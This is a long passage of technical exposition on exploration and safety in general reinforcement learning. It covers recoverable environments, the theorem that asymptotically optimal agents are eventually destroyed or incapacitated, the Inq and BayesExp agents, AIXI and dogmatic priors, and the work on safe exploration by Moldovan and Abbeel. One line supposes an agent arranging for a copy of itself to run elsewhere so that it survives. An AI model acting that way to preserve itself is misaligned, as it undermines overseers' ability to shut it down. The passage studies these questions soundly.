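Asymptotic optimality does limit ordinary regret in environments where early errors stop mattering. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if

sup_π | E[V*(hₜ) under the optimal policy] − E[V*(hₜ) under π] | → 0,

where hₜ is the history before step t and V* is on the scale from 0 to 1. In other words, an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a long time and then switches to the optimal one must have prospects almost as good as if it had acted optimally from the start. Worlds A and B fail this test because the difference stays at 1.

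With a constant discount factor, many harmless environments also fail the recoverability test. In the two-state example with a return probability of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the best value is 0.5 in the good state and about 0.454 in the bad one. A policy that takes b just before the switch loses that difference, however late the switch comes. The test therefore makes more sense with a discount function whose effective horizon grows. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t. The horizon that covers 99 per cent of the remaining weight is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step one million, so a delay of ten steps matters less and less. With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes the state only partly.

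The theorem guarantees sublinear regret if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the discount weights are positive, never increase and have a horizon that grows more slowly than the time step t. Recoverability ensures that the agent's position at a late step is almost as good as the one any other policy would have reached, and asymptotic optimality ensures that the agent acts almost optimally from there. Since the horizon is short compared with the time elapsed, a small discounted loss at every late step implies a small average loss. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in recoverable environments. The theorem gives no rate, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes of environments.

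Ryabko and Hutter had used a similar idea in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008). They looked for "self-optimising" policies, which achieve the best possible long-run reward in every environment of a countable class. They showed when such policies exist under a condition called value-stability and under a weaker, simpler condition that they, too, called recoverability. They treated non-recoverable environments separately.

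In an environment that is not recoverable, even an agent that knows everything in advance can have linear regret, because it maximises discounted reward while regret counts all rewards equally. Suppose the agent can choose between half a point per step for ever and one point per step for ten steps followed by nothing. At γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry 65 per cent of the discount weight, so the optimal discounted policy takes the ten points and enters the trap. Its regret is 490 points after 1,000 steps and keeps growing by half a point per step. At γ = 0.99 the first ten steps carry less than 10 per cent of the weight, so the agent chooses the steady income. The discount function with the growing horizon does not prevent the problem, because its horizon is still short at the start and the first ten steps carry about 92 per cent of the weight.

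## The theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent is destroyed or incapacitated

Suppose an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the real environment meets one further condition. Cohen and colleagues proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021) that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually becomes unable to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation. The theorem rules out a cautious agent that avoids both outcomes and is still asymptotically optimal, even though the standard is loose enough that an agent can lose everything at its first step and meet it.

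### Environments, contexts and events

An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. It is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities to any desired accuracy. The environment's behaviour may change over time. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the agent observes nothing and earns a reward of 1 only when it correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite".

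A context is a condition on the history so far, such as "the robot is at the top of the stairs". A context is decidable if a program can always tell from the history whether it holds. An event is a condition on the entire infinite history, such as "the robot breaks at some point" or "the robot uses the stairs only finitely often". No finite history can settle whether the robot uses the stairs only finitely often, so the theory needs events as well as contexts.

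An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a decidable context that keeps recurring for ever
- a computable policy
- a number of steps k
- a probability ε greater than zero

such that following the policy for k steps from that context always causes the event with a probability above ε. Suppose a delivery robot passes a staircase every day, and driving forward for three steps from the top would break it at least 1 per cent of the time. Its destruction is then accessible infinitely often. If the owner walls off the staircase and no other danger remains, its destruction becomes inaccessible.

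The further condition is the No Heaven assumption. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, it requires that, with probability 1,

lim sup V(hₜ) < 1,

so the agent's prospects must not keep coming arbitrarily close to perfect. The assumption allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often. If the environment pays 1 on 99 steps out of every 100 and nothing on the other, the value at γ = 0.99 never exceeds about 0.994. World A breaks the assumption once the agent has chosen action a, because it then receives a reward of 1 for ever. Nothing could be better, so the agent has no reason to explore further. Cohen and colleagues point out that designers could create this situation by giving an agent near-maximal rewards for ever and letting it recognise that they had done so, but this would amount to freezing its policy.

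### Why the agent must try everything

The central step is the "Try Everything" lemma. For any decidable context that recurs forever, any computable deterministic policy and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps from that context infinitely many times.

The proof is by contradiction and is easiest to follow for a single action. Suppose a robot keeps passing a button and, with positive probability, presses it five times and never again.

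1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is 1. This world is computable, since its program needs only the program of the real world and a counter. The robot must therefore be asymptotically optimal there too.
2. The robot never presses the button a sixth time, so it sees the same things in both worlds and has no evidence about which one it is in.
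3. In the second world, pressing the button has a value of 1 every time the robot passes it. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of what the robot actually does stays below 1 by some margin. If it earns 0.6, for example, it falls short of the optimum by 0.4.
4. The robot passes the button infinitely often, so this shortfall never goes away. The robot is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts step 1.

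The same argument works for any other finite number of presses. Each of these numbers has probability zero, and so does the chance that any of them occurs, so the robot presses the button infinitely often with probability one.

The argument extends to longer behaviours by induction. Suppose the policy is to press the button, open a hatch and climb in. The robot presses the button infinitely often, so it has infinitely many chances to open the hatch. If it opened the hatch only five times, it would not be asymptotically optimal in a world where the sixth opening leads to heaven. It must therefore open the hatch infinitely often and, for the same reason, climb in infinitely often.

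The induction matters because discounting can make a distant heaven unattractive. At γ = 0.99, a permanent reward of 1 that starts 199 steps from now has a value of only about 0.14, so an agent that already earns 0.5 would not pursue it. But at each stage of the induction, the agent only has to take one more step.

This requirement applies even when the agent has evidence that an action is harmful, because however many times the action has gone badly, there is a computable world in which the next attempt leads to heaven.

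### From repeated chances to certain destruction

The theorem states that for any event, with probability 1, the event happens or becomes inaccessible. To prove it, suppose the event is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent follows the dangerous policy for k steps from the recurring context infinitely many times. Some of these attempts may overlap, but infinitely many do not. Each separate attempt causes the event with a probability of at least ε, whatever happened before, so the probability that the event has not happened after N attempts is at most

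(1 − ε)ᴺ,

which goes to zero as N grows.

| Chance of destruction per attempt (ε) | Attempts until destruction is 50% likely | Attempts until destruction is 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |

The argument needs a single ε that works for every attempt. Suppose the robot's owner adds padding to the staircase after each fall, so that the first fall breaks the robot with probability 1/4, the next with probability 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. Even if the robot falls infinitely often, it has a 50 per cent chance of never breaking. Because the probabilities approach zero, no single ε works for every fall, so the robot's destruction counts as inaccessible.

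### The version for weak asymptotic optimality

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to make its average shortfall go to zero, so it can neglect opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a weaker theorem for it, that every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Here the dangerous context must occur regularly, meaning at a positive fraction of all time steps in the long run. A staircase that the robot passes every 100 steps meets this condition, but one that it passes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not, even though the robot passes it infinitely often.

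The published proof has a gap for behaviours of more than one step. It shows that the agent cannot be one step away from an untried heaven at a positive fraction of time steps. This does not imply the proof's conclusion that the situation can occur only finitely often. An agent could press the button infinitely often but ever more rarely, and ignore the hatch each time, without affecting its average.

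The conclusion holds when heaven is close enough to be worth pursuing from the start. For an agent that earns 0.5 at γ = 0.99, this covers behaviours of up to 69 steps. The conclusion also holds for behaviours of any fixed length if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit, because a fixed delay then becomes negligible. If γ stays at 0.99, however, the argument does not show that an agent earning 0.5 must ever follow a 200-step path into a trap.

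The paper describes Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Catt (2022) changed this to "asymptotically optimal in mean" in the version included in the thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, neither property generally implies the other, so neither theorem applies directly to Thompson sampling. However, Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling also satisfies the lemma.

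### Why this goes further than the result for regret

Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality still leads to destruction or incapacitation, even though it is a much weaker guarantee that holds regardless of earlier losses.

The theorem also covers a far wider range of environments than finite MDPs. In a finite MDP, the effects of an action in a given state never change, so the agent can stop testing it after enough attempts. To model a world that changes at the sixth press of a button, an MDP would need a different state after each press. Cohen and colleagues argue that the real world is not a fully observable MDP with finitely many states. If their result held only for such MDPs, one could hope that the problem would fade as AI improved, as they expect self-driving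 car crashes to do.

They draw a practical warning from this about methods that assume a communicating environment. An algorithm that wrongly assumes noise follows a bell curve often performs only slightly worse as a result, but one that wrongly assumes it can recover from every error may fail catastrophically, because that assumption rules out catastrophe.

### How BayesExp and Inq explore

Simple random exploration is not enough for asymptotic optimality in every computable environment. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times in the first million steps on average, and this number grows without limit. But if something important is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which sums to 1, so the agent may never discover it. Making the exploration probability decay more slowly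 helps in this example but fails for events that are rarer still.

BayesExp and Inq ("Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner") instead explore according to how much they expect to learn. Both start with a prior probability for every computable environment and update it with each observation. If w(ν) is the probability of environment ν before some observations and w′(ν) its probability afterwards, the information gain is the sum over all environments of

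w′(ν) log₂(w′(ν)/w(ν)).

An action that reveals which of two equally likely worlds is real has an information gain of 1 bit. If the agent is already 99 per cent sure of the answer, the same action has an expected information gain of 0.08 bits.

Lattimore and Hutter devised BayesExp, and Leike later updated it in his thesis. The agent normally maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. When the most informative plan for the coming effective horizon has an expected information gain above a threshold that falls over time, the agent follows that plan for the whole period. The prior's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, is finite, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information in total. With an entropy of 10 bits and a threshold of 0.1 bits, for example, the agent can expect at most 100 exploratory periods. Exploration therefore becomes rare, which makes the agent weakly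 asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

Committing to long explorations prevents strong optimality, because the agent's value falls sharply every time it begins one. Inq avoids this by deciding afresh at each step. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* defines an m-step expedition as the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

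min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × (expected information gain)},

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. It also considers expeditions that could have begun a few steps earlier, since otherwise it could never complete one. The upper limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 per step for a two-step one, and the limits are small enough that all the probabilities together never exceed 1. To complete a two-step expedition, Inq must choose to continue it twice, which has a probability of at most 1/144 (apart from cases where it takes the same actions for another reason).

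The proof of strong optimality also uses the finite entropy. If the probability of exploring with an m-step expedition exceeded some fixed level c infinitely often, Inq would complete the expedition with probability at least cᵐ each time. Its expected information gain would then be infinite, which the finite entropy rules out. So every exploration probability goes to zero, which can happen only if Inq has little left to learn from any expedition. By then, Inq can accurately predict the results of any plan up to a given length, so the plan that looks best is nearly optimal. This requires a horizon that does not keep growing, because otherwise Inq would need to predict ever further ahead.

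In tests on grids without traps, approximate versions of Inq and BayesExp performed about equally well. Both did better than Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid, where they always had a reason to visit new cells. In an environment with traps, exploring this thoroughly leads the agent to them.

Cohen and colleagues state, without a separate proof, that both agents satisfy the Try Everything lemma even if the No Heaven assumption fails. This is because they explore for information, whether or not they could earn more reward. In a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step and has a door leading to a permanent reward of zero, an agent that only has to be asymptotically optimal may stay forever. Inq still gives some probability to worlds in which the next visit to the door has a new effect, so it expects to learn something there and, by the lemma, eventually goes through.

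### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. An agent may survive far longer than matters in practice, especially if the danger lies at the end of a long and unlikely sequence of actions. For example, Inq continues a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100 at each step. If it could reach a trap only by choosing to continue such an expedition ten times in a row, this would take more than 10³⁰ attempts on average. A trap one action away is much more dangerous, since Inq may take that action up to half the time while it still expects to learn a lot from it.

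No one can build the agents that the theorem describes, because no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. But the proof uses only a small part of this class, namely environments that match the real world except that some behaviour leads to heaven after a certain number of attempts. An agent that considers far fewer possible worlds faces the same problem if they include all of these environments.

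"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the definition supports. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would be odd to call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself, but argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, losing every means of self-destruction would mean a huge loss of capacity. They note that mental hospitals know even a pen can be dangerous. This argument is persuasive when the agent can do less in the same surroundings. But the definition also covers an agent that keeps all its abilities while its surroundings become safe, like the robot whose owner pads the stairs.

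Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, interpreted incapacitation as a state in which destroying the agent is physically impossible. He thought this unlikely, so he expected the agent to be destroyed eventually. The paper's definition is weaker, requiring only that no recognisable situation with at least a fixed chance of destruction keeps recurring. An agent can therefore count as incapacitated even if its destruction remains physically possible for ever, because the danger may shrink steadily or be one that no program could recognise from the agent's history.

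The event can be something other than destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, but they see problems with any simple definition. For instance, if an agent arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stopped working, some people would say it had survived.

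The theorem applies equally to "the robot injures a pedestrian" and to "the robot makes a thousand deliveries in a row". Each of these either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem does not determine which comes first, and the order matters because destruction can make all the good events inaccessible. The theorem therefore supports a claim about danger only if we also judge that disaster will remain a real possibility in the environment.

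### Can an agent rule out strange worlds?

The most obvious objection is that a sensible agent need not take every computable world seriously. One reader raised it in the discussion of *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Michael Cohen's online post introducing the paper. The reader was confident that the laws of physics would not change tomorrow, so saw no need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen agreed that one can be fairly sure about physics, but replied that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty people must still either forgo some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies, or risk destroying themselves. Slowing down research in areas that might produce a disastrous technology would be an example of the safe option.

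The paper illustrates the same choice with a childhood memory. One of its authors used to wonder whether he would fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous. Most people would call his decision not to jump good judgement, but it fails asymptotic optimality because there is a computable world in which he would have flown.

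Shah raised a different objection, that some exploration can be safe. Someone trying an unfamiliar food does not know whether they will like it but can be confident that it is not poisonous. Likewise, an agent with a good model of the world could explore only where it was uncertain about the reward but confident that no permanent harm would follow. Such an agent would never test some possibilities, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. Shah's objection is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it does count against Cohen's advice in the post, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", by which he meant that a person or another trusted party should explore on the agent's behalf. However, in an unfamiliar environment, the agent would need to become confident about which actions are safe without having tried the dangerous ones.

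If asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal, researchers need another. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the lesson was not simply to use Bayes-optimal agents, which may stop exploring. Cohen answered that how much such agents explore depends entirely on their prior. The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee stronger than Mentee's but weaker than asymptotic optimality that would not doom the agent, and they left the search for one to future research.

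Later work has mostly used the theorem as a starting point. Catt writes that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, "essentially it will die", which leaves out both the No Heaven assumption and the case where the agent's surroundings become safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes the result as a fundamental problem, because an agent must eventually explore every finite sequence of actions to learn an optimal policy in a general environment, even if some of them do irreversible harm. The paper concludes that in such environments an agent cannot guarantee its safety alone and needs outside guidance.

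## The Bayes-optimal agent: how its prior decides what it dares to try

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep testing actions even when all its evidence suggests that they are harmful. A Bayes-optimal agent tries an action only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm under its beliefs, so it can stop exploring before it destroys itself. But those beliefs start from a prior, and some priors make the agent avoid harmless actions forever or walk into a trap.

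### AIXI

The best-known Bayes-optimal agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as possible and gives environment ν the prior weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it gets about a thousandth of the weight. The rule comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the theory does not specify which machine to use.

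AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then follows the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν) V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the discounted reward that π would earn in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can run this agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no algorithm can even approximate it through a series of improving guesses, although this is possible for a version that is allowed to fall short of the best expected reward by a small fixed margin.

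An agent that maximises this average needs no separate rule for how much to explore. In the earlier example of a safe half point per step against a 1 per cent chance of a full point, Thompson sampling eventually takes the gamble and probably ends up in the trap. A Bayes-optimal agent compares 0.5 with 0.01 and always chooses the safe action, because nothing it sees changes the comparison.

A Bayes-optimal agent can also do better than Thompson sampling where nothing is dangerous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a row of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose there are 100 other machines, the first pays 0.995, and γ = 0.99. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses half a point over 100 pulls, while Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and loses about 50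 points.

### One early try, and then no more

Cohen and colleagues work through a small example of an agent that explores at first and then stops. A safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

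At step 0, the risky action already pays with probability 1/4. If it does, the agent can repeat it for ever, which has a value of 1. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to the safe action, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of one try is therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

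Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out all starting steps up to 100, and the probability that the action will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try, however long the agent waits, is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent should never try again. The safe action gives it no new information about the risky one.

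The same calculation shows how the agent weighs danger. A try is worthwhile only if its probability of success is above a threshold that depends on the cost of failure:

| Cost of a failed try | Discount factor | Probability of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| One step's reward | 0.9 | 1/11 |
| One step's reward | 0.99 | 1/101 |
| All future reward | any | 1/2 |

After a failure at step m, the probability that the action will ever yield a reward is 1/(m + 3). At γ = 0.9, a single failure at step 8 or later therefore ends exploration permanently. At γ = 0.99, a lost step matters less, so a single failure has this effect only from step 98 onward.

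The agent may be wrong to stop exploring. If the risky action starts yielding reward at step 150, the agent loses half a point per step forever and never finds out. But it believes the chance of missing out like this is less than 1 in 100. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given what their theorem implies for agents that never stop.

### Orseau's proof that AIXI stops too soon

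Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. As Lattimore and Hutter report, Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and the refutation applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

The version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment with a fork. One action gives a reward of 1/2 and returns the agent to the fork. The other sends it on a long detour with no reward. A detour that begins at step t lasts until only 1/t of the discount weight remains, so at γ = 0.9 a detour from step 100 takes 44 steps.

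1. Suppose the agent takes the detour infinitely often. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects when it sets out must fall towards zero.
2. This environment is deterministic and always predicts correctly what the agent sees. Its probability therefore never falls below its prior weight w. The agent could earn 1/2 per step there by staying at the fork, so it can always expect at least w/2.
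3. A value cannot fall towards zero and also stay above w/2. The agent must therefore take its last detour at some finite step.
4. A second environment is identical up to that step, but any later detour leads to a permanent reward of 1. The agent has no evidence of the change and never takes the detour again, so its value stays 1/2 below the optimum for ever.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It does not occur in ergodic MDPs with finitely many states if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. A Bayes-optimal agent is then strongly asymptotically optimal, because exploring the whole environment takes up a vanishing share of the horizon.

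*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. This is true, but the certainty need not come from evidence. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but its predictions about actions it hasn't taken may rest entirely on its prior.

### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that for any computable policy π, however poor, one can construct a prior that makes AIXI follow π.

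Let ξ be the mixture of all computable environments that AIXI would normally use. Leike and Hutter define an environment that gives the same observations and rewards as ξ while the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure from π, the environment gives a reward of 0 for ever. They then mix the two, with probabilities

1/(1 + ε) for the punishing environment and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Every computable environment still has a positive probability, so this is a valid universal prior. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure from π leads to hell.

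Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and ξ predicts a value of V for continuing. The punishing environment predicts the same, so continuing is worth at least V. A different action is worth 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, which gives at most

(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

If V is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. With ε = 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects an average reward of more than 0.01, even if another action would in fact give a reward of 1 forever.

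Experience cannot correct the belief in hell while the agent follows π, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations and Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. After a million steps, the agent is still 99 per cent sure that it is in the punishing environment. A single departure from π followed by a positive reward would refute that belief, but the agent never deviates.

Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent earns a third of the points, while random guessing would earn half. On a row of slot machines, the agent can get stuck on any machine with a positive average payout. It abandons π only if its expected reward falls to ε or below, when it has little reward left to lose. On the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next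 reward is unaffected by the dogmatic prior, because threats about later rewards can't deter it.

The same construction can send the agent into a trap. Suppose π begins by going through a door that, in the true environment, leads to zero reward forever. The ordinary mixture still gives π a positive expected value, because the door leads to rewards in some computable environments. If ε is smaller than that value, AIXI goes through the door at once. The lack of reward may later weaken its commitment to π, but by then no policy can earn any reward. Ebtekar and Cohen note in a footnote that whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them depends on its prior.

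In some environments, departing from π really does lead to hell. The dogmatic agent is then right to avoid it, while an asymptotically optimal agent eventually departs from π and loses all future reward. An agent that follows π sees the same data whether or not departures lead to hell.

A prior has much less influence on pure prediction than on action. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, so changing the universal machine adds only a bounded number of errors. The machine behind the dogmatic prior can run any program written for the ordinary machine if the program is lengthened by about log₂(1/ε) bits. With ε = 0.01 that is seven bits, which would cause a predictor only a few more errors. The same seven bits can permanently lower an agent's reward, because an agent chooses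 which data it sees.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claimed that AIXI is universally optimal and discussed its Pareto optimality. As with survival bandits, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too when the class contains all computable environments.

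If a policy ρ does better than π in some environment, there must be a history after which the two choose different actions. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes π's action and 0 for ever if it takes any other. π does better there, so ρ does not improve on π in every environment. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

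For any policy and any rival, there are environments in which the policy does better than the rival. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Even a robot that never moves is Pareto optimal, because in some computable world its first movement would lead to hell.

AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, provided the measure and the agent use the same prior. The measure averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, and AIXI maximises this average. If the two priors differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Under some priors, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of universal machine.

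### Proposed repairs

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that, at step t, starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t. Each burst lasts about log t steps. They expected similar exploration to make AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal. BayesExp is another agent of this kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy.

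These additions remove the lasting influence of a bad prior but bring back the danger that Cohen and colleagues identified. Leike and Hutter themselves doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good goal, partly because BayesExp must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Optimistic agents have the same weakness. Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed that such agents can be asymptotically optimal in some classes of environments. Ebtekar and Cohen object that they are vulnerable to traps, as UCRL2 was in the two-state example.

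Another approach keeps Bayes-optimality and looks for a natural universal machine that would exclude strange priors. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another. Each machine would simulate others at random, with short translation programs more likely, and would be weighted by how often it came up in the long run. But no stable set of weights exists. A simpler rule would accept only machines that can exchange programs with a standard machine using few extra bits. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The rule would also accept some dogmatic priors, since translation in one direction takes only seven bits at ε = 0.01, and translation in the other takes few bits if π is as simple as "never move".

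According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a Bayes-optimal agent can learn to act optimally from a history that another policy generated, if that policy explored enough. An agent could try to generate such a history itself by exploring for some number of steps and then switching to its Bayes-optimal policy, but it cannot tell when it has explored enough without knowing the true environment.

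A criterion that ignores the prior seems unable to keep the agent cautious. To correct a prior that wrongly treats an action as deadly, the agent must take that action, but it would then also have to take the action when the prior was right. Asymptotic optimality requires this exploration, which leads to the destruction theorem, while Pareto optimality avoids the problem only by accepting every policy. A prior based on real knowledge of the dangers is therefore an advantage, and the practical question is which priors let an agent learn safely.

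### Missing probability and pessimistic values

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a different source of caution in AIXI. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore sum to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, with no reward afterwards.

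Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment in which action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 has a value of 1. For one that always takes action 2, the probability of still being active halves at each step as well, and the value is

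2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent prefers the safe action. This depends on death being worth less than life. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which agents with only negative rewards behave suicidally, since for them a death worth zero is an improvement.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers all ways of filling the gap and uses the least favourable one, a calculation known as the Choquet integral. If rewards cannot be negative and 0 is possible, the worst continuation is zero reward for ever, and the result is the same as under the death interpretation. AIXI's usual formula therefore already contains a form of pessimism. They acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

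The strength of this pessimism depends on the lowest reward the agent considers possible. In their example every reward is 1 or 2, so the worst continuation still gives 1 per step. Always taking action 2 therefore guarantees a value of 1, plus an extra point for each step the agent survives, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Its value rises from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent now prefers action 2, which will probably soon end the interaction. Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent more cautious by including large negative rewards among those it believes possible.

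## Prior knowledge: exploring only where return is likely, and priors that can be learned safely

People learning a dangerous skill usually stay where they can undo their errors. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it just off the ground, sets it down again, and at first stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. They apply the same idea to learning agents, letting them explore only where they can probably return. The agent uses its prior to estimate the probability of return, so the rule is only as reliable as the prior, but nobody has to tell the agent in advance where the traps are.

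### Policies with a probable way home

The agent starts in a home state and has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible MDP. It explores until someone recalls it at a random time, perhaps because fuel is running low, and then switches to a return policy. The recall has probability 1 − γ at each step, so at γ = 0.99 it comes after about 100 steps on average. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

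P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the environment, chance events and the time of the recall. The designer chooses the safety level δ, which is the required probability of success (in the earlier regret bounds, δ was the probability of failure). Setting δ to 1 is too strict for most physical systems, since some unlucky sequence of events can always break them.

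This kind of safety is a property of the whole policy, so a simpler list of forbidden states and actions cannot express it. Suppose a ledge has a 2 per cent chance of giving way each time a robot crosses it. At δ = 0.9 the robot may cross once and come back, because it gets home with probability 0.98² ≈ 0.96. It may not keep crossing back and forth indefinitely, even though that policy uses the same states and actions.

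The definition also requires one return policy for all the possible worlds together, because a way home can exist in every world without the agent knowing which way it is. Suppose a passage has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent considers both arrangements equally likely. A way home exists in either case, but no return policy finds it more than half the time. The agent would face the choice between Worlds A and B on its way back.

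The agent also cannot average the possible worlds into one MDP and test its policy there. Suppose the door home is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. In the averaged MDP, each push independently opens the door with probability 0.5, so at least one of ten pushes succeeds with probability 0.999. In reality, the agent's probability of getting home is 0.5, however often it pushes.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that the exact definition leads to an NP-hard problem, so an efficient way to solve it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Their proof encodes a logical formula, made of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", in the agent's way home. For each clause, the agent must pass through one of three states, and each state lets it through only if the corresponding part of the clause is true. The agent considers all combinations of truth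 values equally likely. If it leaves home and waits at the far end, it has some chance of returning exactly when some combination makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

The proof shows slightly less than the theorem states. The theorem is about whether any δ-safe policy exists, but in this construction the agent could stay at home, which is always safe, so the proof shows only that checking a particular policy is hard. The proof also relies on very small safety levels. With 20 variables, a single suitable combination has a probability of about one in a million, so the proof does not show how hard the problem is at δ = 0.98.

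### A lower bound that a computer can calculate

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this difficulty by using a lower bound on the probability of return. They calculate it in the averaged MDP but add a penalty for uncertainty. Let P(s′) be the unknown probability that an action leads to state s′, and let p(s′) be its average under the agent's belief. The penalty for the action is the sum over all next states of

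E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))].

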